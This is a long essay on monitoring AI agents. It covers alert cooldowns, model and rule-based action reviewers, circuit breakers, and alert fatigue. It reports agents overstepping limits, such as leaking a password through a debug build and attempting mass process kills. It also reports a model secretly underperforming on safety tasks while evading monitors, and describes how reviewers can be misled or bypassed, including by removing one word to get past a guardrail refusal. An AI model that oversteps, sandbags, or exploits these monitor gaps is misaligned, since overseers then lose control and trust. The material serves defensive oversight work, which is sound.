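Operators can add safeguards so that a suppressed alert still leaves a trace or reaches someone. The most basic one is to log every suppressed alert. Products differ in what they keep:

| Mechanism | What it stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic suppression | Repeated alerts with the same key | The first alert, a count and the source events |
| Elastic exception | The alert itself | The source events, if the company kept them |
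| Elastic snooze | Notifications and other automatic responses | All alerts |
| Sentinel pause | The rule's searches | The source events |
| Defender for Cloud suppression | Notifications | The alert, marked "Dismissed" |
| Alertmanager limit by name | New alerts over the limit | A total of dropped alerts |

The Defender for Cloud entry comes from Microsoft's guide to the product, which protects cloud systems. NeuralTrust, whose product checks agents for risky configurations, similarly hides muted alerts from active views but keeps them in the history. Alertmanager records each alert it mutes only if the operator turns on an experimental event recorder. If the recorder sends events through Kafka, a system for passing messages between programs, it drops events when its 1,024-event buffer is full, which is most likely during a flood of alerts.

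A log of suppressed alerts would let an investigator find agent B in the two-agent timeline. But the log doesn't notify anyone, so B could continue until someone had another reason to investigate.

To address this, the software can send a closing count at the end of the cooldown if it suppressed any alerts. The person on duty would then learn of B's action at 10:05, two minutes after it happened. The message should name the agents, as in "2 more matches, from agents A and B", because "2 more matches" alone would make it look as if agent A had repeated itself. Elastic keeps a count of suppressed alerts, but an analyst has to look for it in the list of alerts. For most types of rule, Elastic caps the number of suppressed alerts, by default at 100 or 500 per run, so the count may be too low in a large flood of alerts. If the cooldown keeps being renewed and never ends, the closing count never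 arrives, which is another reason to set a maximum silence.

Letting higher-severity alerts break through a cooldown works well for the password rule in the build repair, because its critical alert would get past a cooldown started by a high-severity one. It works less well for the connection to an unfamiliar server. harombe rates forbidden outgoing connections as medium, below the operator's high-severity rule for refusals, so if the two rules shared a cooldown, a refusal alert would suppress a later connection alert. Intezer's *Alert fatigue is costing you* argues that this problem is widespread, because each security product assigns severity without evidence from the others. Intezer sells software that investigates alerts, so it benefits if customers distrust severity labels, but the build repair supports its point. Operators could also let an alert through when it involves a new agent,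 rule or destination, whatever its severity.

Reserved capacity means giving critical rules their own token bucket. In the flood of harmless retries, this would raise a critical alert's chance of going out from 1.5% to nearly 100% if critical alerts are rare. Falco similarly gives each event source its own limiter, so a flood from one source can't use up another's allowance. But a minor rule can still crowd out a critical one that uses the same source. Even with reserved capacity, an attacker who can trigger a critical rule at will could empty its bucket. Grouping without a cap is therefore safer for critical alerts than a separate cap.

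Manual mutes should expire. Alertmanager's silences last for a set time, and Elastic's snooze ends automatically. Suricata's *Global-Thresholds* describes suppression entries with no end-date setting, so they stay until someone removes them. In the Tokyo example, an expiry date would have ended the mute when the employee came home. Expiry helps less in a second case from Mate Security, where an attacker takes over a trusted backup server, because the server keeps doing backups and its owner would probably renew the mute each time. A narrower exemption helps more. In one of Elastic's examples, an exemption applies only when a particular account acts from a particular address, so the rule would still fire if an intruder used another account on the same server.

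Operators should also monitor who creates mutes, since an intruder or an agent with administrative access could silence the relevant rule before acting. Detection.FYI's *Azure Alert Suppression Rule Created or Modified* describes a rule that detects new or changed mutes in Microsoft's cloud, and recommends restricting who can make them. Vendors also add mutes. According to itelio's *New built in alert tuning rules for Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, which reprints a Microsoft notice, Microsoft turned on new built-in tuning rules by default on 18 February 2026. The affected alerts leave the open queue but remain available to investigators, and customers can turn the rules off.

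### Choosing a cooldown

A sensible cooldown for repeated alerts with the same key is about as long as the operator usually takes to deal with one. If that takes 15 minutes, a 300-second cooldown can send two more alerts while someone is already working on the first. After 15 minutes, another match is worth an interruption because it suggests the response failed or never began.

Elastic's default comes close to this without requiring a good estimate. When an analyst closes an alert, Elastic ends the suppression early, and the next match creates a new alert. The suppression runs for the full set time only if nobody closes the alert first.

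A cooldown with a broad key can also hide a different attack, so the operator has to consider how fast harm can be done. If the software sends a closing count, the longest safe cooldown is

time until serious harm − detection delay − response time

The detection delay is the time between the event and the rule's match. In Sentinel it can be about ten minutes, because scheduled rules run at most once every five minutes and Microsoft delays each run by another five minutes so that late records can arrive. The table assumes that delay and a response time of 15 minutes. The times until harm are illustrative.

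| Possible harm | Time until serious harm | Longest safe cooldown |
|---|---|---|
| An agent slowly copies a customer database | 120 minutes | 95 minutes |
| An agent runs up a large cloud bill | 40 minutes | 15 minutes |
| An agent sends out a password | 1 minute | None |

The formula doesn't apply without a closing count, because a single suppressed match may never reach anyone, however short the cooldown. In that case, the operator needs a grouping key narrow enough to separate one agent from another.

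NeuralTrust similarly suggests, as defaults, paging the security team immediately about critical risks and having the platform team review high risks in its daily meeting. A day's delay is reasonable for most of the problems its product finds, such as an agent with excessive permissions that nobody has misused yet, but it would be far too long for an agent that is already copying data.

Removing the cooldown would not have solved the problem in the password case, because the connection opened 50 seconds after the build printed the password. Few people on duty could have stopped an agent in that time, and only software could have stopped the connection from opening.

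## Letting software review or stop an action before a person is alerted

Some practitioners want a model to read the log first and pass on only what matters to a person, because a model can read far more of it than a person can. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, already uses models for triage. Others want software to block dangerous actions before they run, because an alert about a leaked password can't undo the leak.

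Several products both block an action and alert a person. When an agent built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents, attempts a risky call, Microsoft's Defender blocks the call, then raises an alert and links the alert with related activity into a single incident. The person reading the alert is responding to a failed attempt, which is much less urgent than a completed one.

### How well people check an agent's actions

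The best argument for having software review actions first is that people do it badly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the experiment replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

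The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer at work, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. But its figures from ordinary use support the same conclusion. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. People seem able to judge an agent's work, but stop reading when the questions are minor and frequent.

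### Rules select the actions and a model reviews them

Having a model review every action is expensive. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, an October 2026 study from Purdue University, tests a cheaper setup in which fixed rules, called the gate, determine which pending actions a model reviews.

The gate uses single-event and sequence rules. A match uses one model call instead of a person's attention, so these rules can be much broader than alert rules. In the build repair, a rule could select any script that an agent runs after the harness refuses it access to a credentials file. Alerting a person each time would be a nuisance, because agents often run scripts after a harmless refusal. But a model could review each case and might detect `--debug` before the build printed the password.

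The reviewing model receives the agent's task, its recent records and a description of the rules that matched. It sees the agent's commands, messages and reasoning in full, but ordinary tool output is shortened. One "malicious" verdict or three "suspicious" ones flag the run.

The researchers didn't write the final rules by hand. They began with a single rule, which selected every action that could change something or send information out, and a generic set of instructions for the reviewer. The model that reviewed the actions also served as the optimiser. In that role it studied the harmful runs that the system had missed and the harmless runs that the system had flagged, and proposed new rules and instructions together. The researchers kept a revision only if it raised this score:

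J = TPR − FPR − λ × C / C₀

TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. C is the average number of tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers charge for) that the reviews use per run, and C₀ is the original version's average. λ is the weight given to cost. The study used 0.1, so cutting the original version's cost to zero would count only as much as catching another 10% of all harmful runs.

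Five rounds of tuning on 80 runs raised the score from 0.325 to 0.829:

```text
Original:  0.475 − 0.050 − 0.1 × 34.3/34.3 = 0.325
Tuned:     0.950 − 0.075 − 0.1 × 15.7/34.3 = 0.829
```

J gives the detection rate and the false positive rate equal weight, which suits a training set in which half the runs are harmful. In a company where nearly all runs are harmless, raising both rates by one percentage point would add far more false alarms than catches, so an operator should probably give the false positive rate more weight.

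### Results on 149 test runs

The researchers tested the system on recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of workplace tasks in which simulated colleagues sometimes press an agent to do something unsafe. They kept only runs that a rule-based checker and a model labelled the same way, which removed the hardest cases. The test set had 81 harmful and 68 harmless runs, all on tasks held out from the optimiser.

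| Version | Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs flagged | Reviews per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action reviewed | 81.5% (66) | 11.8% (8) | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Original gate | 37.0% (30) | 13.2% (9) | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Tuned gate | 72.8% (59) | 5.9% (4) | 2.33 | 14,600 |

Compared with reviewing everything, the tuned gate used 69% fewer tokens and halved the false positives, a reduction of only four runs, but it caught seven fewer harmful runs. It reviewed about a third as many actions as the original gate but caught twice as many harmful runs, so the reviewer's better instructions probably mattered a lot, as well as the better selection of actions to review.

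Full review caught ten harmful runs that the tuned gate missed. In five of them, the gate skipped the action that would have revealed the problem: a software upgrade, a call made through Python, a final report and two clicks in a web browser. The benchmark records the number of the clicked page element but not the text on the button, so no rule could have identified what the agent clicked. For those two clicks, better logging would have helped more than a better reviewer. In the other five runs, the model reviewed the relevant actions, but its verdicts were too mild or too few to flag the run.

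The results were worse on a separate validation set of 74 runs. The tuned gate caught 78.0% of the harmful runs but flagged 24.2% of the harmless ones (8 of 33), double the rate before tuning. These runs should have been easier, since 32 of the 51 tasks also appeared in the training set. The researchers attribute the false positives to harmless runs that repeatedly drew "suspicious" verdicts. Counting three such verdicts as a detection added eight catches and one false positive on the test set, but two catches and five false positives on the validation set. The two sets together had 12 false positives in 101 harmless runs, so an operator would be safer planning for a rate of about 12% than for the test set's 5.9%.

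The reviewing model was Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Anthropic's safety guardrails refused 15 of the 347 review requests, apparently because the traces contained harmful material. The researchers counted each refusal as a detection, and 14 of the 59 detections on the test set depended entirely on a refusal. If they had ignored refusals, the true-positive rate would have been at least 55.6%. The exact figure is unknown because reviewing stopped at the refusal.

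In one case, the guardrails refused a task because it asked the agent to take screenshots "silently" every few seconds, then accepted it once the researchers removed that word. Only one of the 15 refusals concerned a harmless run, so a refusal was a good sign of danger in this test. Refusals would be a poor guide at a security company, where agents routinely read malicious emails.

The Purdue researchers also simulated two attacks on groups of cooperating agents, one to obtain a secret key and one to destroy a data store. The system caught all ten attack runs in each case, flagged none of the ten harmless runs, and used over 80% fewer tokens than full review. But the harmless runs didn't include legitimate sensitive operations, the cases most likely to confuse a reviewer. The study measured token use but not delay.

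### What the reviewing model should read

A reviewing model may read text that an attacker wrote. The Purdue system allows this risk so that the reviewer can trace an action to its source. In the study's example, a phishing email leads one agent to persuade another to add the sender to a list of trusted addresses, and the reviewer traces the change back to the email. The same email could contain instructions aimed at the reviewer.

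Anthropic's classifier, by contrast, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' output or the agent's explanations. This keeps instructions hidden in a web page from reaching the classifier directly and prevents the agent from arguing for its own plan. The classifier did worse on Anthropic's test of overeager actions when the omitted text was put back. When it received only tool calls, it let fewer dangerous actions through but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Without tool output, however, the classifier can't check where a detail came from. If the agent cancels job "abc123", it may have found that ID in a query result or invented it.

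Anthropic's classifier has two stages. A fast filter answers only yes or no, and if it flags an action, a model reasons about it more carefully. The results show both benefits and drawbacks to this second check.

| | Harmless calls wrongly blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Simulated data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

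In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user who tells an agent to "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change) hasn't approved overwriting the project's history.

Some outside evidence suggests that reviewers resist hidden instructions. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to try 72 attacks ten times each. Against OpenAI's Codex, 19.03% of attempts succeeded with no restrictions and 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review on, so Auto-review stopped about 70% of the attempts that would otherwise have worked. No attack succeeded against Claude Code in auto mode, but only 0.09% of attempts succeeded without it, so the test is little evidence of how much protection Anthropic's classifier adds. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which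 could change its result.

In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI report that, in attack tests, the reviewer could be misled into approving commands. They also warn that Auto-review checks only requests to leave the sandbox, so a model that hides its intentions could act inside the sandbox without review. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its monitors had mostly failed to detect a model secretly underperforming on safety research tasks.

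### Blocking with fixed rules

Fixed rules aren't open to this kind of persuasion. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe how their firewall handles a tool call:

1. It extracts all the text from the call's arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting.
2. It compares the text with 22 patterns for known attack techniques, such as attempts to open sensitive files or to slip extra commands into a database query.
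3. It checks the call against the operator's policies, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person.

The agent stays suspended while a person decides, for up to five minutes.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the researchers' test and flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were database queries that contained an "OR" condition, which attackers also use.

A perfect score on 48 attacks is limited evidence that the firewall is reliable. A firewall that missed 6% of attacks would have about a 5% chance of stopping 48 in a row. Only two of the attacks tried to send data out, and a firewall that missed half of such attacks would stop both a quarter of the time. These calculations assume that the attacks were a random sample of what an operator will face, but the researchers based them on documented techniques, which the patterns are designed to match. The test therefore shows that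 the patterns work on familiar kinds of attack, and Yuan and colleagues concede that new variants may get through. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a different system for checking tool calls, reports that its pattern filter alone caught only about 13 of 50 adversarial prompts in one benchmark.

The false-positive result is more informative because it comes from 500 calls, though it depends on what an agent does. At the company with 500 agents and 200,000 tool calls a day, a 1.2% rate would mean 2,400 wrongly flagged calls a day. Agents that query databases would have more calls wrongly flagged, unless the operator turned off the "OR" pattern for those tools, as Yuan and colleagues suggest.

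Stricter rules can block many more harmless calls. *Parallax* (2026) tested a similar system on 280 attacks and 50 harmless calls. The default settings blocked 277 attacks and no harmless calls, while the strictest settings blocked every attack and 36% of the harmless calls. The researchers had already added rules to close gaps found in testing, so the scores partly reflect rules written for these attacks.

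Fixed rules would also work poorly for the build repair. The command `./build.sh --debug` doesn't look like an attack, and a firewall that checks the agent's tool calls can't monitor what the script does once it starts.

### Circuit breakers

Checking calls individually doesn't prevent damage that builds up over many acceptable calls. A circuit breaker stops an agent that takes too many actions in a set time. For example, an operator might allow 20 deletions in ten minutes. If the agent attempts a 21st within that time, the harness refuses it and all further deletions until a person resets the breaker.

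An ordinary rate limit protects less than a breaker because it lets the agent continue in the next period. With a limit of 20 deletions every ten minutes, an agent could delete 240 files in two hours, while a breaker would stop it at 20. One setting in ai-tool-guard puts excess calls in a queue. This works well for a service that charges per request, but a queued deletion still happens.

A limit on an agent's total tool calls is usually too loose to prevent destructive actions. *Governed MCP* includes a rate limit to stop floods of calls and runaway loops, and Aegis allows each agent 100 calls a minute. The agent in the build repair made only six calls in four minutes, so Aegis's limit would not have stopped it. DZone, a website for software developers, recommends separate circuit breakers for an agent's total time and calls, for high-risk actions such as payments and deletions, and for movements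 of sensitive data.

A breaker should count the things an action affects, not just the commands. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. A breaker that counted a bulk command as one action might have allowed it.

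The limit also has to be higher than normal work requires. By default, *laravel-ai-circuit-breaker*, laravelsecurityaudit's add-on for web applications, only counts and logs. This lets operators see how often it would have stopped harmless work before they turn on enforcement, but it provides no protection until they do. This kind of breaker also doesn't help when a single action, such as sending out a password, does all the harm.

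### Failing open and failing closed

If a checker crashes or takes too long to answer, the system can either fail open, letting the action go ahead unchecked, or fail closed, refusing the action.

Copilot Studio can send each proposed tool call to an outside checker, along with recent messages and the output of earlier tools. The checker has one second to answer, according to Microsoft's preview documentation and Pangea, whose security product can act as the checker. That is very little time for a model that reasons before it answers. If no answer arrives, the agent goes ahead by default, though customers can choose to block the request.

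Codex blocks an action when its reviewer times out, according to *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (2026), a post on an independent blog about Codex. OpenAI has Codex tell the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe, so the agent needn't abandon a good plan because the reviewer was slow. Once enforcement is on, the breaker from laravelsecurityaudit refuses calls when an agent exceeds a limit, but lets them through if the breaker itself has an internal error.

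If failures are random, failing open seems to add little risk. Suppose a checker fails on 0.1% of the 200,000 daily calls, and one call in 10,000 is dangerous. Failing closed would stop 200 calls a day, nearly all harmless, while failing open would let one dangerous call through unchecked about every 50 days.

But attackers can deliberately cause failures, for example by making a request so long that the checker times out. Aegis guards against a version of this by treating a call as suspicious if it contains more text than the firewall can extract. The Purdue researchers recommend failing closed when the reviewing model refuses to answer. Otherwise, an attacker could get an action approved by including text that the model's guardrails reject.

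Operators can choose whether to fail open or closed separately for each type of action. Failing closed makes sense for payments, deletions and anything that sends data out, while a search of public documentation can fail open with little risk. Operators should test whichever behavior they choose. *AgentTrust* (2026), which describes a checker that uses rules first and a model for unclear cases, includes 13 automated tests to confirm that the system fails safely when a component breaks.

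### What users do when software blocks too much

Users often turn off controls that get in their way. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with "python", which lets an agent run almost anything. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

A stricter control can therefore make a company less safe. If a control catches 95% of dangerous actions but half the users disable it, it stops fewer than half of those actions, assuming the users who disable it face the same risks as the rest. A control that catches 80% and that everyone leaves on does much better. For its automated code reviewer, OpenAI similarly considers precision more important to usability than the share of problems caught.

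Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the monitoring company Coralogix, says in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* that requiring a person's approval for every action on live systems made agents nearly useless during incidents. Assaraf recommends letting agents run read-only queries within an approved scope, checking reversible changes more closely, and requiring a person's approval for irreversible ones.

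Another remedy is to make a wrong block less disruptive. In OpenAI's illustration of 10,000 Codex actions, 720 went to Auto-review, which refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. The Purdue system shuts the agent down, so a false positive can end the whole task. At the rates in the study, it would shut down between one in 17 and one in four harmless runs. Shutting down the agent requires a far more accurate reviewer than refusing an action and letting the agent try something else.

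### Which responses to automate

OpenAI's August 2026 guide for companies recommends limiting automatic responses to clearly bounded containment steps that the company has approved in advance, and keeping people in control of serious or ambiguous incidents. The guide also warns against relying on a reviewing model alone to prevent something that must never happen automatically. For example, a model can flag a connection that looks odd, but a network rule should block destinations the company hasn't approved.

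Stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate steps, and a company may need both. In the build repair, shutting down the agent would not have canceled the password it exposed. Canceling the password would not have closed the connection, which might have been carrying other data. An operator could divide the response like this:

| Response to the build repair | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
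| Block the outside connection | Software | It affects one action, and a person can allow it later |
| Pause the agent | Software | The run can resume |
| Revoke the agent's temporary access | Software | The operator can issue new access after a review |
| Change the package server's password | A person | Other builds may stop working |
| Shut down all 500 agents | A person | Nearly all of them are doing harmless work |

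Attackers could also exploit the last two if software carries them out. Someone who could get an agent to set off the alarm could halt every build, or all of the company's agents, without stealing anything.

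## How many alerts are false and what that does to the people who read them

People who want more alerts and people who want fewer disagree about how many alerts are false and whether false alerts make staff worse at noticing real ones. Arithmetic settles much of the dispute over how many are false. The effect on attention is harder to establish, and the best measurements of it come from hospitals.

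### Why most alerts about rare events are false

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, then among a million people, 99 of the 100 who are sick test positive, and so do 9,999 of the 999,900 who are healthy. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they overlook the base rate, which is how common the disease is.

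Axelsson then applies the calculation to a small computer network that writes a million log records a day. If the network suffers two intrusions a day and each leaves ten records, only 20 of the million records come from intrusions. If a detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would still be false. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson predicted that security staff would quickly learn to ignore every alarm if so few were real, even if they had time to investigate them all. The paper has no data on how staff behave.

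The same formula works for agents, where *p* is the share of runs that are harmful:

precision = (TPR × *p*) / (TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*))

Take a true-positive rate of 72.8% and a false-positive rate of 5.9%, the test results in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, and suppose that one run in 10,000 is harmful. In 100,000 runs:

```text
Harmful runs:       10 × 0.728 =     7.3 true alerts
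Harmless runs:  99,990 × 0.059 = 5,899   false alerts
Precision:         7.3 / 5,907 = 0.12%
```

At the company with 500 agents and 2,000 runs a day, the system would send about 118 false alerts a day and one real alert a week, so about one alert in 800 would be real. Precision was 94% in the test, where 59 of the 63 flagged runs were harmful, because more than half of all the test runs were harmful.

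For half the alerts to be real, the number of false alerts would have to fall from 5,899 to 7.3. That requires a false-positive rate of 7.3 / 99,990, or about 0.0073%, which is one false alert in roughly 13,700 harmless runs. Catching all ten harmful runs without reducing false alerts would raise precision only to 0.17%.

One in 10,000 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Harmful runs | True alerts per 100,000 runs | False alerts per 100,000 runs | Precision | False-positive rate at which half the alerts are real |
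|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 728 | 5,841 | 11% | 0.74% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 73 | 5,894 | 1.2% | 0.073% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7 | 5,899 | 0.12% | 0.0073% |

A vendor would also struggle to show that its product had reached the lowest of these rates. To be 95% confident, it would have to test the product on about 41,000 harmless runs with no false alerts. The test that produced the 5.9% figure had 68 harmless runs.

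A few badly fitting rules can cause a large share of false alerts, and an operator who fixes one such rule may remove thousands of them without missing any more harmful runs. The calculation is too pessimistic in this respect, because it spreads false alerts evenly over harmless runs.

### Intezer's count of alerts about AI

Intezer, the vendor of alert-investigation software mentioned earlier, published figures in August 2026 that show how uneven false alerts can be. Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, reviewed about 16.9 million security alerts from many companies. About 73,000 of them, or 0.43%, involved AI tools or agents. Fishbein sorted these into three groups:

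| Group | Share | Approximate number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 94.1% | 68,700 | The genuine installer for Anthropic's Claude app sets off a rule for ransomware |
| Real exposure | 5.8% | 4,200 | An agent copies every password stored on a Mac into a temporary file in order to read one |
| Attack | 0.02% | 15 | A phishing email imitates an AI company |

None of the confirmed attacks was carried out by a company's own agent. The attackers were outsiders who used the names of well-known AI companies as bait. Anyone looking only for hijacked agents would have found none among the 73,000 alerts.

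About one in 17 of these alerts identified a real problem if exposures count, and about one in 5,000 if only attacks count. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, collected a much larger data set of 115 million network alerts from the security team at an Illinois supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. In slides, Yang (2024) reports 227 confirmed attacks at the centre over the two decades to 2022. Even if all of them had happened in the four years of the alert data, there would have been only one for about every 500,000 alerts.

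In Intezer's data, a single detection rule at one customer produced 55% of the AI-related alerts that the software rated "critical". The rule treated Expand.exe, a standard Windows program for unpacking files, as a sign that an intruder was copying tools between machines, but a developer's coding agent was using it to set up a shell. Correcting that rule would have removed those alerts. Among the noisiest rules, 77% to 99% of alerts concerned harmless activity.

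Intezer's software automatically closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts, passed 5.4% (roughly 3,900) to a person, and marked the rest for follow-up. It had classified only 79.8% as benign, so it must have closed at least 1,400 alerts that it had classified as suspicious or malicious. Those closures may have been correct, but a customer would want to know the reasons for them.

Intezer sells automated triage and classified the alerts itself, so it has an interest in finding that most alerts need no human attention. If its software mistook an attack for ordinary work, the attack would be counted as noise, and 15 such mistakes would mean there were twice as many attacks as reported. The figures also leave out any harm that set off no alert, so they can't be used to calculate the true-positive rate.

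Fishbein reports that alerts about AI rose 685%, nearly eightfold, between February and June 2026, and gives the same figure for their share of all alerts. Intezer took on new customers during the study, which would raise the number of alerts even if nothing changed at any one company. Fishbein also mentions 18-fold growth in six months, which must include time outside February to June, the months in which reporting was stable across regions. Every full month was higher than the one before, so the upward trend is clear, but neither multiple is a sound basis for an operator's staffing plans.

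### More alerts than anyone has time to read

Crogl, which sells software for security teams, commissioned the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, to survey 649 IT and security staff in North America. Their organisations receive an average of 4,330 alerts a day and "detect and investigate" 37% of them, according to Crogl's *New Research Reveals Enterprises Investigate Just 37% of Daily Security Alerts* (2026). TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports that an average of seven people manage those alerts, and that 43% of organisations consider themselves effective at finding and responding to them.

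These averages are hard to take literally. If seven people investigated 37% of 4,330 alerts a day, each would handle about 229, or one every two minutes in an eight-hour shift. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reports an average of 75 minutes per investigation, based on another 2026 survey that the vendor Prophet Security ran among 250 security professionals. At that speed, seven people would get through 45 alerts a day. Ponemon's respondents probably counted as investigated some alerts that software had checked or that someone had only glanced at.

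An average can also overstate how many alerts a typical team receives. In the Prophet survey, the median organisation received about 100 alerts a day, but a few very large ones pulled the mean close to 1,000 (Kohgadai, 2026, *State of AI in the SOC 2026*).

Respondents to Prophet's survey said their teams never investigate 28% of alerts, and 60% said one of these had later become a serious incident. According to IT-Online, 40% had disabled detection rules or considered doing so because they had nobody to investigate the results. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), which another vendor sponsored, calculates that a company with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts to give each alert ten minutes.

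All this is evidence of a shortage of time, which is different from alert fatigue. A team with too few hours leaves alerts unread even if everyone on it is attentive, and hiring more people would help. If people have stopped paying attention because the alerts are usually wrong, new staff will probably stop too.

### Whether false alerts lower attention

Studies disagree on whether security staff see false alerts as a problem. In the survey for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), 14 of 20 practitioners agreed that their tools often raise false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate, from the study's 21 interviews at seven security centres. Kokulu and colleagues (2019) found that the staff they interviewed did not see false positives as a significant problem. Neither study measured whether false alerts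 made people respond more slowly or miss more attacks.

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts at a European security centre six cases built from the centre's own alarms, with more than 30,000 logged events behind them. The analysts had to decide whether each alarm was a real security problem and explain why. They decided correctly 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Neither experience nor confidence predicted who would explain correctly. The analysts knew they were in a study and had only six cases, so the results reflect skill more than fatigue. An analyst who closes an alert for the wrong reason may make a serious mistake later, when a similar-looking alert has a different cause.

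Hospitals have better data on attention to alerts because their systems record each alert and how staff responded. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covers 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York City over three and a half years. The records included almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

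Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for such low rates. People may be overloaded, receiving more information than they can sort, or desensitised, responding less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it.

Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit. If the starting acceptance rate were 20%, one more reminder would lower it to 14%. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. The results therefore suggest that overload depends more on the number and repetition of alerts than on how busy people are, and they provide no evidence that clinicians become desensitised to alerts.

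The study was observational, so other differences between clinicians might explain part of the effect. Those who received more reminders may have rejected them because the advice suited their patients less, not because they were inattentive. One result was in the opposite direction, since clinicians who received more drug warnings accepted more reminders. The earlier research that Ancker and colleagues cite is also mixed. In one study, the response rate to an alert about recruiting trial patients fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, but a well-known review found no link between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

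Research on bedside monitors is closer to on-call work. In the pilot study *Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) found that nurses at a children's hospital responded more slowly after many alarms that needed no action. The researchers then filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 patients in Philadelphia. In that larger study, the number of such alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response time, as Bortz (2017) reports in *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition*.

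Nurses took 5.5 minutes to respond when earlier alarms had needed intervention and 10.7 minutes when they hadn't, so past usefulness did seem to matter. They took 1.2 minutes for alarms about a potentially fatal heart rhythm and 10.4 minutes for other alarms. According to HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017), they also slowed down towards the end of the working day. Bonafide and colleagues think nurses use rules of thumb to guess whether an alarm is life-threatening. That is sensible when fewer than 1% of alarms need any action, the figure given in PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017). The difference between 5.5 and 10.7 minutes may also partly reflect good judgement about which patients were sicker.

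The nurses could rely on this rule of thumb because the alarm for a fatal rhythm usually warranted a quick response. But in Intezer's data, a security analyst who hurried only to "critical" alerts about AI would have been responding to Expand.exe more than half the time.

Controlled experiments are rarer. *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* describes a trial in which 16 nurses worked in a simulated 20-bed unit, each with and without a wearable device that helped them triage alarms. They received 30 alarms in each 90-minute part, only 10% of which mattered. Nurses responded faster to real emergencies with the device, which is evidence that better information about each alarm can help even when the number of alarms stays the same. The trial can't establish whether more alarms lower attention, because the researchers never varied the number.

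Evidence about how people feel is much more consistent. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites research in which 75% to 79% of intensive care nurses had stress and disturbed sleep related to alarms, and Yang's slides report that 70% of security staff said managing alerts affected them emotionally. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than nurses who received fewer than ten. According to the review, the study relied partly on self-reports and can't establish a cause. A tired nurse may still answer the alarms that matter, but stress is a good reason to cut false alerts whether or not it affects performance.

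The measured behaviour partly supports Axelsson's prediction. People respond less to alerts that are repetitive or have seldom been useful, but the evidence is mixed on whether a large number of alerts alone makes people less attentive.

### Approval prompts

A permission prompt is an alert that stops the agent until someone answers. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of these prompts, and its August 2026 figure was 97%. Many people take such figures as proof that users click without reading.

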